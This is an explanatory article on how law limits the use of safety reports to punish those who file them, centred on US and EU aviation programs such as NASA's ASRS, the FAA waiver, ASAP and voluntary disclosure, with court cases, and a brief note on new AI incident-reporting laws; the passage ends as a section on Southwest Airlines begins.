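# Legal limits on using safety reports to punish the organizations and people who file them

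## What does it mean to limit the use of a safety report?

A safety report is an account of an accident, a near miss, an error or a hazard that someone sends to a regulator, a neutral body or an employer so that others can learn from it. Some laws limit how the recipients may use such a report, especially to punish the person who wrote it or the people it names. Civil aviation has had such limits since the 1970s. California and New York have more recently passed laws that require large AI developers to report certain serious incidents, which raises the same choice about whether to limit the use of those reports.

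Suppose a pilot takes off from Teterboro, a business-jet airport in New Jersey near the larger Newark airport. The departure procedure requires the aircraft to stay at 1,500 feet until it passes a set point, then climb to 2,000, because airliners landing at Newark pass overhead. The pilot drifts up to 1,750 feet too early, sees the mistake and comes back down. No other aircraft is near. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says in a safety notice on Teterboro departures that controllers record a deviation once it exceeds 300 feet, so quite possibly nobody on the ground has noticed this one. The pilot can report the mistake or keep quiet.

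Real crews often make this mistake, and some admit it. AIN's *Confusion Triggers ASRS Report at TEB* (2012) quotes a Gulfstream captain who climbed through the 1,500-foot limit on a gusty day and wrote that "the bottom line is the crew made the error."

Accounts like that one go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the FAA. Between February 2005 and February 2007 it received 173 of them about Teterboro departures, which its analysts read together for NASA ASRS's *High Density Airspace and Traffic Mix* (2007). Two thirds involved a climb past the assigned altitude. Controllers had intervened in 52% of the incidents, so for many of the rest the crew's own account may be the only record. In 17% the crew had set the wrong altitude in the altitude selector, an easy mistake when the spoken clearance includes the words "maintain 2,000 feet". The analysts also found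 that the type size and layout of the departure chart were poor, although few of the pilots had complained about this, and chart makers revised it. The FAA's *Teterboro, New Jersey, TEB-5 SID* (2008), a notice to operators, lists the reports among the reasons for an exhaustive review of the procedure, which the agency left unchanged because the airspace is so tight. An inspector who saw only one report could have concluded little more than that one crew had made a mistake.

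Nobody knows how many altitude deviations go unreported. ASRS receives several thousand reports of them a year, and according to NASA ASRS's *Altitude Deviations* (2008), these could be more than half of all that occur or only a small fraction.

The pilot has reasons to say nothing. The law firm Shackelford describes *Administrator v. Saghafi*, in which a commercial pilot received a 160-day suspension for a 500-foot deviation that brought the aircraft too close to another. AOPA's *Enforcement Actions*, a guide from the US pilots' association, lists the FAA's recommended suspensions, which run from 20–60 days in the lowest range to 150–270 in the highest. The Teterboro pilot would probably get off much more lightly. According to Flying's *Dude, You're Busted*, the FAA now keeps formal enforcement for intentional, reckless or fraudulent conduct and for pilots who fail to cooperate with its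 corrective program. Still, the pilot loses almost nothing by staying silent, while a report creates new evidence, written by the only witness. The US Supreme Court's *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), a decision on compelled testimony that supplies much of the vocabulary in this area, similarly observes that in crimes such as bribery, the only people who can give useful evidence are often the ones who took part.

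### Six legal tools

A legislature that wants the pilot to speak up can offer several different things, and people tend to call all of them "immunity".

Confidentiality hides who wrote the report. NASA removes identifying details and returns the slip with the pilot's name to the pilot. The FAA's circular on the system, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), commits the agency to not asking for the report. Reports of accidents and crimes are an exception, and NASA passes those on with the names attached. Confidentiality helps only if the enforcer has no other way to identify the pilot. An inspector who already has the aircraft's registration from a radar recording doesn't need the report for that.

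An evidentiary privilege keeps a statement or document out of legal proceedings. It matters most against private plaintiffs, such as a passenger hurt in a sudden descent who may sue the airline and want its internal reports as evidence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs safety reporting in European civil aviation, does not require such a privilege in civil or criminal courts. Its preamble allows each member state to extend the ban on using reports as evidence to those courts, and leaves the right of third parties to sue entirely to national law.

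A use restriction bars a particular body from using a report for a particular purpose. Under section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the FAA will not use reports "or information derived therefrom" in any enforcement action, except for accidents and criminal offences. The rule does not mention airlines, state prosecutors or people with lawsuits. A restricted body may also still use a report for other purposes. In its guidance on the European regulation, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, accepts that an authority may take any measure that safety requires, including suspending a licence or requiring extra training. A pilot grounded for two months may struggle to tell whether the suspension is protective or punitive, since the difference lies in the authority's reasons.

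Under a waiver of sanction, the regulator investigates and may find a violation, but it imposes no penalty because the person reported. The FAA offers this to pilots who report promptly and meet other conditions. Since the FAA does not see the pilot's report, the waiver matters only when the agency has learned of the climb some other way. The waiver does not remove the finding of a violation. Shackelford describes a case in which two airline pilots could benefit from a waiver but still had the violation against them, and Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report* points out that professional pilots may need a clean record to stay employable and insurable.

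Full immunity for the conduct, which American lawyers call transactional immunity, rules out punishment for the event itself, regardless of the evidence or its source. US aviation came close to this from 1976 to 1979. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a timely report protected everyone involved in an incident from FAA discipline, and the agency dropped its investigation when it learned that a report existed, with exceptions for accidents, crimes and the worst conduct. Langhorne Bond, who then headed the FAA, objected that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another." The protection shrank in 1979 to the waiver just described.

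Protection from employer retaliation limits what the airline can do to its staff. Without it, a pilot who was safe from the regulator could still lose their job. The European regulation forbids employers to subject staff to "any prejudice" on the basis of information a reporter has supplied, except in cases of the gravest misconduct. Finland's transport regulator, Traficom, reads this broadly. Its *Just culture* applies the ban to discrimination and to hindering someone's work, as well as to formal penalties.

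| Tool | Whom it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The body that holds the report | Punishment by anyone who identifies the person from other evidence |
| Evidentiary privilege | Courts, and through them the prosecutors, regulators or private plaintiffs the law covers | Proof of the same facts by other witnesses or recordings |
| Use restriction | Only the body the rule names, often a regulator, and only for the purpose it names | Use by everyone else; use for other purposes; usually, action on an independent source |
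| Waiver of sanction | The regulator that would impose the penalty | A finding of violation; employer discipline; prosecution; private lawsuits |
| Full immunity for the conduct | The regulator or prosecutor the grant covers | Private lawsuits and employer discipline, unless the grant reaches them |
| Protection from retaliation | The employer | Action by regulators and prosecutors; private lawsuits; discipline on unrelated grounds |

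Actual laws combine these protections. The Teterboro pilot who files with NASA gets confidentiality, a use restriction and, if the pilot meets certain conditions, a waiver. All three apply to the FAA.

### Derivative use and independent sources

Suppose a use restriction covers the pilot's report, but an inspector has read it. If the inspector shows the report to a judge, that is direct use, which the restriction plainly forbids. If the inspector instead uses the date and time in the report to find the radar recording for those few minutes, then brings a case on the recording alone, that is derivative use. The case depends on the report even though the judge never hears of it.

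If monitoring software instead flags the climb as it happens, and the inspector opens a file before the pilot writes a report, the recording is an independent source. Most use restrictions leave the enforcer free to act on it, and the FAA expressly reserves that freedom in its circular. Pilots also can't count on small errors going unnoticed. Shackelford describes proceedings against two airmen over a 120-foot deviation that a computer had detected.

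The recording is the same in both versions of the story, but the inspector comes to look for it in different ways. The inspector is the person best placed to know how that happened, so it matters a great deal who has to prove it. In 1892 the US Supreme Court found an immunity statute inadequate because it kept out only the witness's own words and let prosecutors use those words to find other evidence. The Court read the later statute in *Kastigar* as barring prosecutors from using compelled testimony even as an "investigatory lead", and as requiring them to prove that their evidence came from a source wholly independent of it. The witnesses in the case objected that a prosecutor might pick up a name from the testimony, or just a sense of where to look, and that cross-examination would never reveal it. The majority thought the government's burden of proof was enough protection against this.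 That seems right only to the extent that a court can test a prosecutor's account of where an idea came from.

*Kastigar* concerns criminal cases and testimony compelled by the state, and it does not settle what a regulator owes to people who report voluntarily. Section 91.25 covers derived information but assigns no burden of proof. This rarely matters for ordinary ASRS reports, because NASA keeps the report and removes the name, and an inspector who never sees a report cannot use it to find other evidence. Confidentiality there serves the same purpose as the burden of proof in a criminal court. When reports go directly to the body that issues fines, that safeguard is missing, and a ban on derivative use is much harder to enforce.

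### Just culture

European aviation law uses a principle called just culture to determine which mistakes deserve protection. Under the definition in Article 2(12) of the European Union's regulation, front-line staff and others escape punishment for what they do, decide or fail to do, as long as it is "commensurate with their experience and training". The definition rules out tolerance for "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts". Gross negligence roughly means a serious disregard of an obvious risk, well beyond ordinary carelessness, though the exact legal test varies by country.

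Just culture protects people who make ordinary errors, while a blame-free rule would also protect those who commit wilful violations. A pilot who sets the wrong height in a hurried cockpit has made the kind of error that trained pilots make, so just culture protects that pilot. A pilot who knows about the level-off at 1,500 feet but skips it to save a minute has committed a wilful violation, even if no aircraft were above. The European Union says in the regulation's preamble that just culture should not absolve people of their normal responsibilities.

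Under a set of principles for aviation from the European Union Agency for Railways (2022), organisations should judge whether conduct matched the person's experience and training, regardless of the outcome. The hurried pilot would therefore deserve the same treatment whether or not an airliner had to swerve. People probably find this hard to do after a crash.

The definition does not itself prohibit anything. The prohibitions are in other articles, especially Article 16. Someone still has to decide which side of the line a particular climb falls on, and that may be impossible without the facts in the report whose use the law restricts.

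### People and companies

Like the pilot discussed so far, an airline can break rules, file reports and pay fines, but the case for protecting it is different.

The European regulation mostly protects individuals. It defines a reporter as a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company, and its limits on disciplinary proceedings and on prejudice by employers protect reporters and the people mentioned in their reports. An airline might try to invoke the regulation's general ban on using reports to attribute blame or liability, since the ban doesn't specify whom it protects. The secrecy rules also distinguish between people and companies. Under the regulation, "disidentified" information omits people's names but may still include the company's, whereas "anonymised" information omits both. In the United States, the aviation organisations whose support ASRS needed agreed to back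 it only after some changes. According to Eisenbraun, one change was to remove all references to individual airlines from the database.

The argument for protecting pilots is that a person who may lose a licence or a job over an honest mistake will tend to hide it. Companies also have reason to fear disclosure, but they set the schedules, choose the training and may save money by doing either badly, so their interests can conflict with those of their staff. The FAA lists fatigue and being rushed before departure among the reasons crews gave for missing the level-off at Teterboro. Such a report may excuse the pilot but implicate the employer. If the law also stops the regulator from using the report against the employer, the airline has less reason to discourage its pilots from reporting these problems, but the regulator can no longer use it to threaten a fine against the party best able to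 change the schedule.

An authority can still act on a report whose use is limited. Under the European regulation, an authority that finds an airline's response to a reported danger inadequate must make sure the airline does more, and it can do this without fining anyone.

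## How do US aviation programs protect the people who report?

An American airline pilot who makes a mistake can usually report it in two ways. A report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System goes to NASA, which withholds the pilot's name from the FAA. A report to the Aviation Safety Action Program goes to the pilot's own employer, and a committee that includes an FAA inspector decides how to respond.

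### Why NASA receives the reports

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The aircraft hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, an essay on confidential reporting, the United pilots reported the incident through their company's new internal program, and United sent a warning to all its pilots. Nobody had a way to pass it on to other airlines.

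The FAA started its own national reporting program in spring 1975. It offered to waive some penalties for people who reported on time, but few reports came in. Eisenbraun traces distrust of the program to an earlier FAA study of near midair collisions, whose participants believed the agency had manipulated or left out the data they supplied. Most aviation organisations opposed the program, and the FAA then asked NASA to take the reports instead. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and its researchers wanted data on human error. NASA's system opened on April 15, 1976. The FAA still funds it, but according to slides from NASA (2017), NASA pays for the director to keep the management independent.

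The 1975 program had also offered a waiver, but the 1976 system differed from it in three ways that could each have persuaded people to report: a new custodian held the reports, reporters had broad immunity until 1979, and the main pilots' and controllers' associations agreed to recommend the system to their members. The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has taken in over 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

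### From the form to the database

Suppose the Teterboro pilot decides to report the early climb. The form has space for an account of what happened and a detachable strip for the pilot's name and contact details. NASA stamps the report with the date it arrives. Two analysts then read it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.

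NASA's analysts first look for crimes and accidents, which the promise of confidentiality does not cover. NASA sends reports of crimes, such as hijacking, bomb threats and drug running, to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and asks people not to submit such reports at all. It sends reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates crashes. The legal definition of "accident" depends on factors such as serious injury or substantial damage. Aviation lawyers writing in Air Facts call the definition very narrow, so a pilot who has had a minor mishap may still be able to report in confidence. The analysts do not look for violations of ordinary flying rules, so the report of the Teterboro pilot's early climb stays with NASA.

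If a report reveals a hazard that needs fixing soon, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to repaint, enlarge and move an X so that crews would not mistake a closed area of pavement for one in use. NASA cannot order such repairs and depends on the airport or the FAA to make them.

The analysts choose some reports for fuller study, and fewer than 20% enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA keeps the strip at first so that an analyst can telephone the pilot with questions. It then returns the strip to the pilot as a receipt and keeps no copy. The analysts remove details that could identify the pilot or anyone else in the report, combine reports of the same event into one record, and code that record for the public database. NASA then destroys the originals.

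After that, NASA no longer has the reporter's name, so it can't disclose it to anyone. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took it over.

This degree of secrecy makes the records a poor guide to exactly what happened on a particular flight, though they are good for finding a confusing chart or a badly marked taxiway. The FAA warns that, outside the alert process, nobody investigates or verifies the reports, and that some reporters may play down their own fault. Once NASA has destroyed the original, nobody can ask the pilot further questions.

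### The ban and the waiver

The FAA makes two separate promises to people who report to NASA, and a pilot can lose one and keep the other.

Section 91.25, a binding regulation, bans the use of reports for enforcement. It protects even pilots who broke a rule on purpose or reported too late to earn a waiver. As lawyers point out in Air Facts, there is "no reason not to file," because only accidents and crimes remove the confidentiality.

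The waiver of sanction appears in Advisory Circular 00-46F, a guidance document that, in the FAA's own words, lacks "the force and effect of law." The FAA regards a report as evidence of a "constructive attitude", and it will not fine the person or suspend their certificate (the American term for a pilot's licence) if four conditions hold:

- The violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate".
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the person lacks the qualifications or competence to hold the certificate.
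- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation of the aviation rules in the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

A pilot who wants the waiver may have to prove they filed by giving the FAA the stamped strip, a part of the report that NASA otherwise keeps from the agency. The strip has a box for the type of event, and AOPA's *Legal Briefing* warns pilots to fill it in carefully because a frank description could amount to an admission. The strip protects only the person named on it. *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (Gilbert, 2007) reports that captains had been filing on behalf of themselves and their first officers, which left the first officers without a waiver.

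A pilot can still qualify for the waiver after a controller has told them of a "possible pilot deviation" and given them a number to call, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*. The Teterboro pilot could wait a week to see whether anyone had noticed the climb, and then report. When the FAA already knows about a violation, the waiver doesn't help it discover one, but NASA still gets the crew's account of why it happened, which a radar recording can't supply.

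Any finding of violation stays on the pilot's record despite the waiver, and it counts under the third condition. A pilot whose suspension is waived this year can't get a waiver for another mistake until five years have passed. Pilots can still file as many reports as they like, because only a formal finding starts the five-year period, but many believe they may file only one report every five years. The rule was harsher in 1979, when any finding since the program began ruled out a waiver.

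Most pilots who needed the waiver seem to have got it, at least in the past. According to *Legal Briefing*, an older AOPA column, more than 90% of enforcement cases against NASA reporters qualified. A later Air Facts article by lawyers found that the FAA was becoming stricter about the first condition.

### When is a mistake inadvertent?

The leading case on that condition is *Ferguson v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1982), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit about an airliner that landed at the wrong airport.

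Lowell Ferguson captained Western Airlines Flight 44 on July 31, 1979. He had more than 12,000 flying hours and a clean record. The flight left Denver for Sheridan, Wyoming, 35 minutes late, so the crew accepted a more direct route, which passed over an airport at Buffalo. Neither Ferguson nor his first officer had flown into Sheridan, and each thought the other had. At about ten at night they saw runway lights, and the first officer landed the Boeing 737. Ferguson realised they were in Buffalo only when the nose wheel sank into the ground beyond the runway.

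The FAA suspended Ferguson's certificate for 60 days. He claimed the waiver, and when the NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals, ruled against him, he went to court. Everyone agreed that he had not meant to land at Buffalo. He argued that "inadvertent" meant "not deliberate", so he met the condition. He also pointed out that earlier versions of the FAA's circular had expressly excluded reckless conduct from the waiver, and that the FAA had dropped those words in 1979.

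The judges disagreed, reasoning that the FAA had rewritten the circular in 1979 to narrow the protection and was unlikely to have begun forgiving recklessness at the same time. They also held that an inadvertent act is one that does not result from "a purposeful choice". Someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who sets the cup on the very edge of the table has not, even if they never wanted it to fall. Likewise, a pilot who misreads the altimeter and flies at the wrong height acts inadvertently, but one who chooses not to look at it does not.

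On this view, Ferguson chose not to study the chart properly, to let the first officer land although the company manual required him to do it himself, and not to use the radio aids to identify the airport. The court estimated that identifying it with the instrument landing system would have taken ten or fifteen extra seconds. It agreed with the NTSB that his conduct was reckless and upheld the suspension. Ferguson objected that under this reasoning any slip with potentially catastrophic consequences would count as reckless. The judges answered that a slip is reckless only when it also shows gross disregard for safety.

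The result seems reasonable on these facts, but the coffee-cup test is hard to apply to smaller mistakes because nearly all of them follow from some earlier choice. The Teterboro pilot who sets the wrong altitude did not choose to climb early, but may well have chosen not to reread the chart. The law firm Shackelford makes this criticism of a later case about restricted airspace around Washington in its commentary *NTSB rejects ASRP waiver of sanction for D.C. ADIZ incursion*. The firm argues that the outcome depends on which of the pilot's acts the decision-maker looks at, and that this uncertainty gives pilots less reason to report.

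A second appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, took a more generous view in *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016). Richard Boeta had flown a small jet from Texas to Florida through airspace where controllers keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000. Operators need FAA authorisation to use that airspace. Boeta relied on a company's authorisation, but the company had removed the jet from it four months earlier, and the court found no sign that anyone had expressly told him. FAA inspectors met the plane on landing. Boeta reported to NASA within ten days, but the FAA still suspended him for 60 days, and the NTSB upheld the suspension because he "chose not to check" the paperwork.

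The majority threw out the suspension. They found that no regulation required a pilot to re-examine the operator's authorisation before every flight, so Boeta's failure to look was inadvertent. They compared him to a pilot who had run out of fuel after failing to inspect the tanks, and whose mistake the NTSB had still accepted as inadvertent. Judge Higginson dissented. He thought carrying on without checking was much like leaving the cup on the edge of the table, because Boeta knew that the company holding the authorisation had not dispatched any of his employer's flights for six months.

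Together, the two decisions suggest that a failure to check counts as a purposeful choice mainly when the pilot had a duty to check. Ferguson had ignored several such duties. This test is clearer for pilots than the coffee cup example, but the Fifth Circuit said that each case depends on its details, and the NTSB has used a different test. According to the dissent in *Boeta*, the board treats a violation as inadvertent when the pilot knew the rule and wrongly believed they were following it, but not when the pilot had never learned the rule.

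The pilot also has to prove that the violation was inadvertent. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction* describes a pilot who failed to climb to 11,000 feet as instructed, blamed the equipment and reported to NASA on time. The judge found that the FAA had rebutted the equipment explanation and that the pilot had not proved the violation was inadvertent. The suspension stood at that stage despite the report.

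The *Boeta* majority worried about the effect of such rulings on reporting, writing that pilots will be less likely to take part if they follow the procedure and then do not receive "the promised protections". Later sections examine whether protections affect the number of reports.

### The Aviation Safety Action Program

NASA's secrecy rules out remedies that require knowing who filed a report, such as extra training for a pilot who keeps setting the wrong altitude. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) allows such remedies. The FAA first published the program's terms in January 1997, according to its *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, and for the first few years the program was a test with one airline's pilots. It now also covers mechanics, flight attendants, dispatchers and other staff at airlines and repair stations that sign an agreement with the FAA and, where there is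 one, the union.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out the current rules. An employee reports to a program manager, usually someone at the company, who passes the report to an event review committee with one member from management, one from the union or employee group, and one FAA inspector. The committee may interview the people involved. It decides whether to accept the report into the program and what, if anything, the employee should do to put things right.

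The committee, made up of representatives from the FAA, the company and the union, decides by consensus, meaning that every member can live with the outcome, even if some would have preferred another. The FAA tells all three parties not to overrule their own representatives and warns that a program will fail if they do. Since 2018, a federal statute has also required the committee to start by presuming that a voluntary report qualifies. But if the members can't agree about a report that involves an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides alone.

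If the Teterboro pilot's committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no action against the pilot, not even the finding of violation that is still possible after a NASA report. This appears to hold even when the agency has independent evidence, since it hands any investigation it has already opened to the inspector on the committee. The pilot may have to undergo training, counselling or a re-examination, which the company should keep out of their personnel file. If the pilot doesn't complete it satisfactorily, they lose the protection and the inspector refers the event to the FAA.

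The committee may also find that the company is at fault. If crews keep missing the level-off because they are rushing before departure, the committee can recommend a schedule change. The company may refuse, but the program manager must record the refusal and the reason. The FAA can handle the airline's own violations through a separate disclosure program.

The committee must exclude a report if the employee was acting outside the scope of their job, was reckless, or knew that the conduct broke a rule. It can make an exception for a pilot who broke a rule to deal with an emergency in flight. It must also exclude reports that appear to involve any of the FAA's "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. It may exclude a report of a repeated mistake that it has already dealt with through corrective action. A late report can also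 count against the employee, unless it is the only source of evidence about the event.

The consequences of a rejection depend on the reason for it. In a Big Five case, the FAA may use the entire report and the committee's interviews as evidence, and can refer the matter to the police. The employer can use the report to discipline the employee. If the FAA later concludes that the event did not involve any of the Big Five, it sends the report back to the committee.

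For other rejected reports, such as one describing a reckless climb, the FAA may not use the employee's account as evidence. But it may use what its inspector has learned of the event, including the date, time, place, flight number and apparent violation, to start what it calls an "independent investigation". With those details, the FAA could easily find the radar recording. Using the details this way is derivative use, which section 91.25 forbids for reports sent to NASA.

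The employer faces a similar limit. Outside the Big Five, it may not use any part of a report to begin or support discipline, whether or not the committee accepts the report. It may still discipline an employee based on information obtained independently of the report, even if the committee accepts the report, as the FAA's chief counsel confirmed in 2015. Tyler Conklin, a lawyer who has written about the program, adds that employers usually don't punish people over accepted reports, and that union agreements can restrict employers further.

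Colleagues of the person who reports are less protected. If a captain's report reveals that the first officer may also have broken a rule, the committee decides whether to invite the first officer to report as well. If the first officer is invited but doesn't respond in time, they lose the chance of protection and the case goes to the FAA.

### Who sees the name and who decides

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Aviation Safety Action Program |
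|---|---|---|
| Who sees the reporter's name | NASA staff, until they return the strip; the FAA if the report describes a crime or accident, or if the reporter claims a waiver | The program manager and normally the whole committee, including the FAA inspector, though a program can redact names |
| Who decides on protection | The FAA, with appeals to the NTSB and the courts | The committee by consensus, or the FAA inspector if it cannot agree on an apparent violation |
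| Result for someone who qualifies | A possible finding of violation, but no fine or suspension | No FAA action, provided the person completes any corrective action |
| Result for someone who does not | The FAA may impose a penalty using other evidence, but may not use the report | The FAA may investigate from the details of the event; in Big Five cases it may use the whole report |
| Limits on the employer | None, though NASA does not give it the name | No discipline based on the report, except in Big Five cases |

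ASAP probably covers a wider range of mistakes than the NASA waiver. It excludes people who were reckless or knew they were breaking a rule, whereas the waiver, at least under *Ferguson*, also excludes people who made a careless choice. A pilot who skipped a routine check without thinking much about it might do better before the ASAP committee. ASAP would probably have excluded Ferguson too, because the FAA defines recklessness for the program much as the court did in his case.

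An employee who reports to ASAP must give a committee their name before knowing what it will decide. In its essay on confidential reporting, NASA argues that people may be less candid in company programs, and that companies may be tempted to suppress reports that make them look bad. NASA is not neutral, since it runs the alternative, but the loss it fears most did happen in 1974, when United's warning never went outside the company. NASA adds that most airline programs support sharing their data with it.

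Pilots can file with both programs. The lawyers in Air Facts advise them always to file with NASA, even when ASAP may cover them. If the ASAP committee rejects the report, a pilot who filed with NASA within ten days can still ask for the waiver, and the FAA still may not use the copy sent to NASA.

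## How can a US airline disclose its own violation without a fine?

A US airline can avoid a fine for its own violation by reporting it under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, provided it meets the agency's conditions and fixes the underlying problem. For example, it could disclose that it missed a required inspection on a jet that has been carrying passengers for weeks. An airline may find a violation on its own or learn of it from an employee's report under the Aviation Safety Action Program, which protects employees.

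The idea of self-disclosure goes back to a 1992 circular, according to AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*. The current terms are in Advisory Circular 00-58C, the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024). Like the circular on the NASA waiver, it does not have the force of law. Airlines, charter operators, repair stations and flight schools can use the program, but companies that must report failures, malfunctions and defects under other regulations cannot.

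The program is a safe harbor, meaning a promise of no penalty or a smaller one for those who meet stated conditions. It is not a use restriction, so the FAA can use the disclosure against an airline that fails the conditions.

### From first notice to closure

The FAA accepts a disclosure only if it meets five conditions:

- The airline told the FAA immediately, and at most 24 hours after detecting the violation, before the agency had learned of it some other way.
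- The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
- It does not raise a reasonable question about whether the airline is qualified to operate.
- The airline took immediate action, satisfactory to the FAA, to stop the conduct.
- The airline has developed, or is developing, a "comprehensive fix" to prevent a repeat, with a schedule and a final audit of its own to check that the fix worked.

The 24 hours run from discovery, so an airline can still disclose an inspection it missed months ago.

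An airline manager first notifies the principal inspector, the FAA official who oversees that part of the airline's work. In the notice, the manager explains how long the problem went undetected and what the airline did to stop it. The inspector can accept the disclosure, send it back for more detail or reject it. A senior manager in the inspector's office must approve any acceptance and has ten business days to review it.

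The airline then normally has ten business days to submit a written report, or 30 calendar days if it needs longer to work out the fix. In the report, it lists the regulations it may have broken, identifies up to five root causes, explains why the violation was neither reckless nor intentional, and supplies evidence of the violation. The report is therefore a nearly complete case file against the airline.

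The inspector can ask for changes to the proposed fix until it is satisfactory, and then monitors the airline as it carries out the work. After the airline completes its audit, the inspector and the senior manager sign off, and the FAA closes the case with an email, taking no action against the airline. If the FAA later finds similar violations from before the disclosure, it leaves the case closed unless the airline failed to carry out the agreed fix.

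In May 2026 the FAA began letting selected airlines handle disclosures through their safety management systems, their required internal processes for finding and controlling risks. The FAA's *Interim Guidance for Accepting a Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (2026) keeps the five conditions and the senior manager's review. Deadlines for the fix now depend on the airline's own risk assessment, in coordination with the inspector, who must have access to the airline's system.

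### What disqualifies a disclosure?

The FAA ordinarily rejects a disclosure that an airline makes during or in anticipation of an investigation or inspection, or in connection with an accident or incident.

An airline must normally disclose a violation before the agency learns of it, but there are two exceptions. The agency can accept a disclosure about something it learned from an Aviation Safety Action Program report or found during a joint audit that the airline had voluntarily agreed to. Without the first exception, an airline could lose its own protection because of an employee's report, which would give it a reason to discourage reporting.

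Repeat violations are harder to disclose without a fine. The FAA decides case by case whether to accept the disclosure. Under a 2012 statute, it checks whether an inspector or an earlier disclosure has already revealed a violation with the same root causes. Two breaches of the same regulation may have different causes, so the second does not necessarily show that the first fix failed.

If the FAA rejects a disclosure, it investigates the violation and may use "the entire content" of the disclosure as evidence, unless it rejected the disclosure because no violation had occurred. The FAA can also reject a disclosure it had already accepted if the airline does not take the promised corrective action, and it can then apparently use that disclosure as evidence too. Pilots who report to NASA have better protection, because the ban on using their reports can still apply even if they lose the waiver.

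This harsher treatment gives an airline a strong reason to finish the repair. It also gives an airline a reason to hesitate to disclose, since it must hand over the facts before it knows whether the FAA will call its conduct reckless.

The mechanic who missed the inspection shares the airline's protection only if the mistake resulted directly from a deficiency in the airline's procedures, it wasn't reckless or intentional, and both the mechanic and the airline reported it immediately. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009) describes a case in the federal appeals court in Washington in which an individual successfully relied on the circular.

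### Routine flight data

Airlines also hold evidence of mistakes that nobody has reported. In a Flight Operational Quality Assurance program, an airline routinely collects and analyses digital data from its aircraft. It might find that its crews tend to descend too fast at a particular airport. The same data could show that the Teterboro pilot climbed early, even if the pilot told no one.

In section 13.401 of the federal aviation regulations, published as the *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the FAA promises not to use this data in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, "except for criminal or deliberate acts". The rule does not define "deliberate". As worded, it would still protect a reckless act that was neither deliberate nor criminal, although recklessness disqualifies a voluntary disclosure.

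To get this protection, the airline needs FAA approval for its program. It must have procedures for correcting the problems it finds, and it must tell the FAA about each correction. It also sends the agency aggregate statistics from many flights but keeps the records of individual flights.

The FAA first proposed a weaker rule that would have banned "punitive" but allowed "remedial" enforcement based on the data. Airlines and pilots' associations replied that this would destroy the program, and they had already said they would stop taking part without protection in a binding regulation. Congress had also directed the agency to propose protection with an exception only for criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA dropped the distinction between punitive and remedial enforcement.

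Despite this protection, a trend in an airline's own data could still lead inspectors to evidence for a fine. The FAA said it would use the aggregate data to decide where to send inspectors, and that it could take enforcement action over what they found. Unlike the rule on reports to NASA, section 13.401 does not mention information derived from the data.

The FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline ignores a danger that its data reveal, or fails to correct a continuing pattern of violations after a warning. The airline keeps protection for data it collected before the withdrawal, but not for data it collects afterward.

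### What Part 193 adds

Even when the FAA promises not to fine an airline, a journalist or competitor can still ask the agency for its files. Congress therefore allowed the FAA to withhold some voluntarily submitted safety information from the public, and the agency's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) implemented that authority as Part 193 of the aviation regulations.

Part 193 protects a kind of information only after the FAA designates it. The agency must find, among other things, that people provide the information voluntarily and that releasing it would discourage them from doing so, according to *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The FAA (2006) designated voluntary disclosures, and the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected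 from Public Disclosure* (2022) covers flight data. The agency then refuses requests for the material under the Freedom of Information Act, the main US law on public access to government records. For a voluntary disclosure to qualify, the airline must label its documents with a set warning.

The protection has several limits. The FAA can share the information with another agency that has a safety or security need for it and promises in writing to keep it confidential. If someone subpoenas the information, the FAA contacts the airline and waits for a court order unless both agree to release it. Information that the FAA obtains from another source is not protected, even if it is identical to what the airline disclosed.

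The FAA may also publish summaries without identifying details to explain a change in the rules, under the Code of Federal Regulations section *Will the FAA ever disclose information that is designated as protected under this part?* (2001). The same section allows the FAA to disclose protected information for a criminal investigation or prosecution, and to correct an unsafe condition that "continues uncorrected". The FAA can add further exceptions for each program.

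Part 193 controls who outside the FAA may see the information, but the FAA can still act on it. An inspector can order repairs because of a protected disclosure, and the agency can use a rejected disclosure as evidence for a fine. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the agency is treating an airline too leniently. In the Southwest case, the agency didn't fully investigate until FAA inspectors complained about their own supervisor.

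### The missed inspections at Southwest Airlines

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s repeatedly for fuselage cracks. The order was an airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft.

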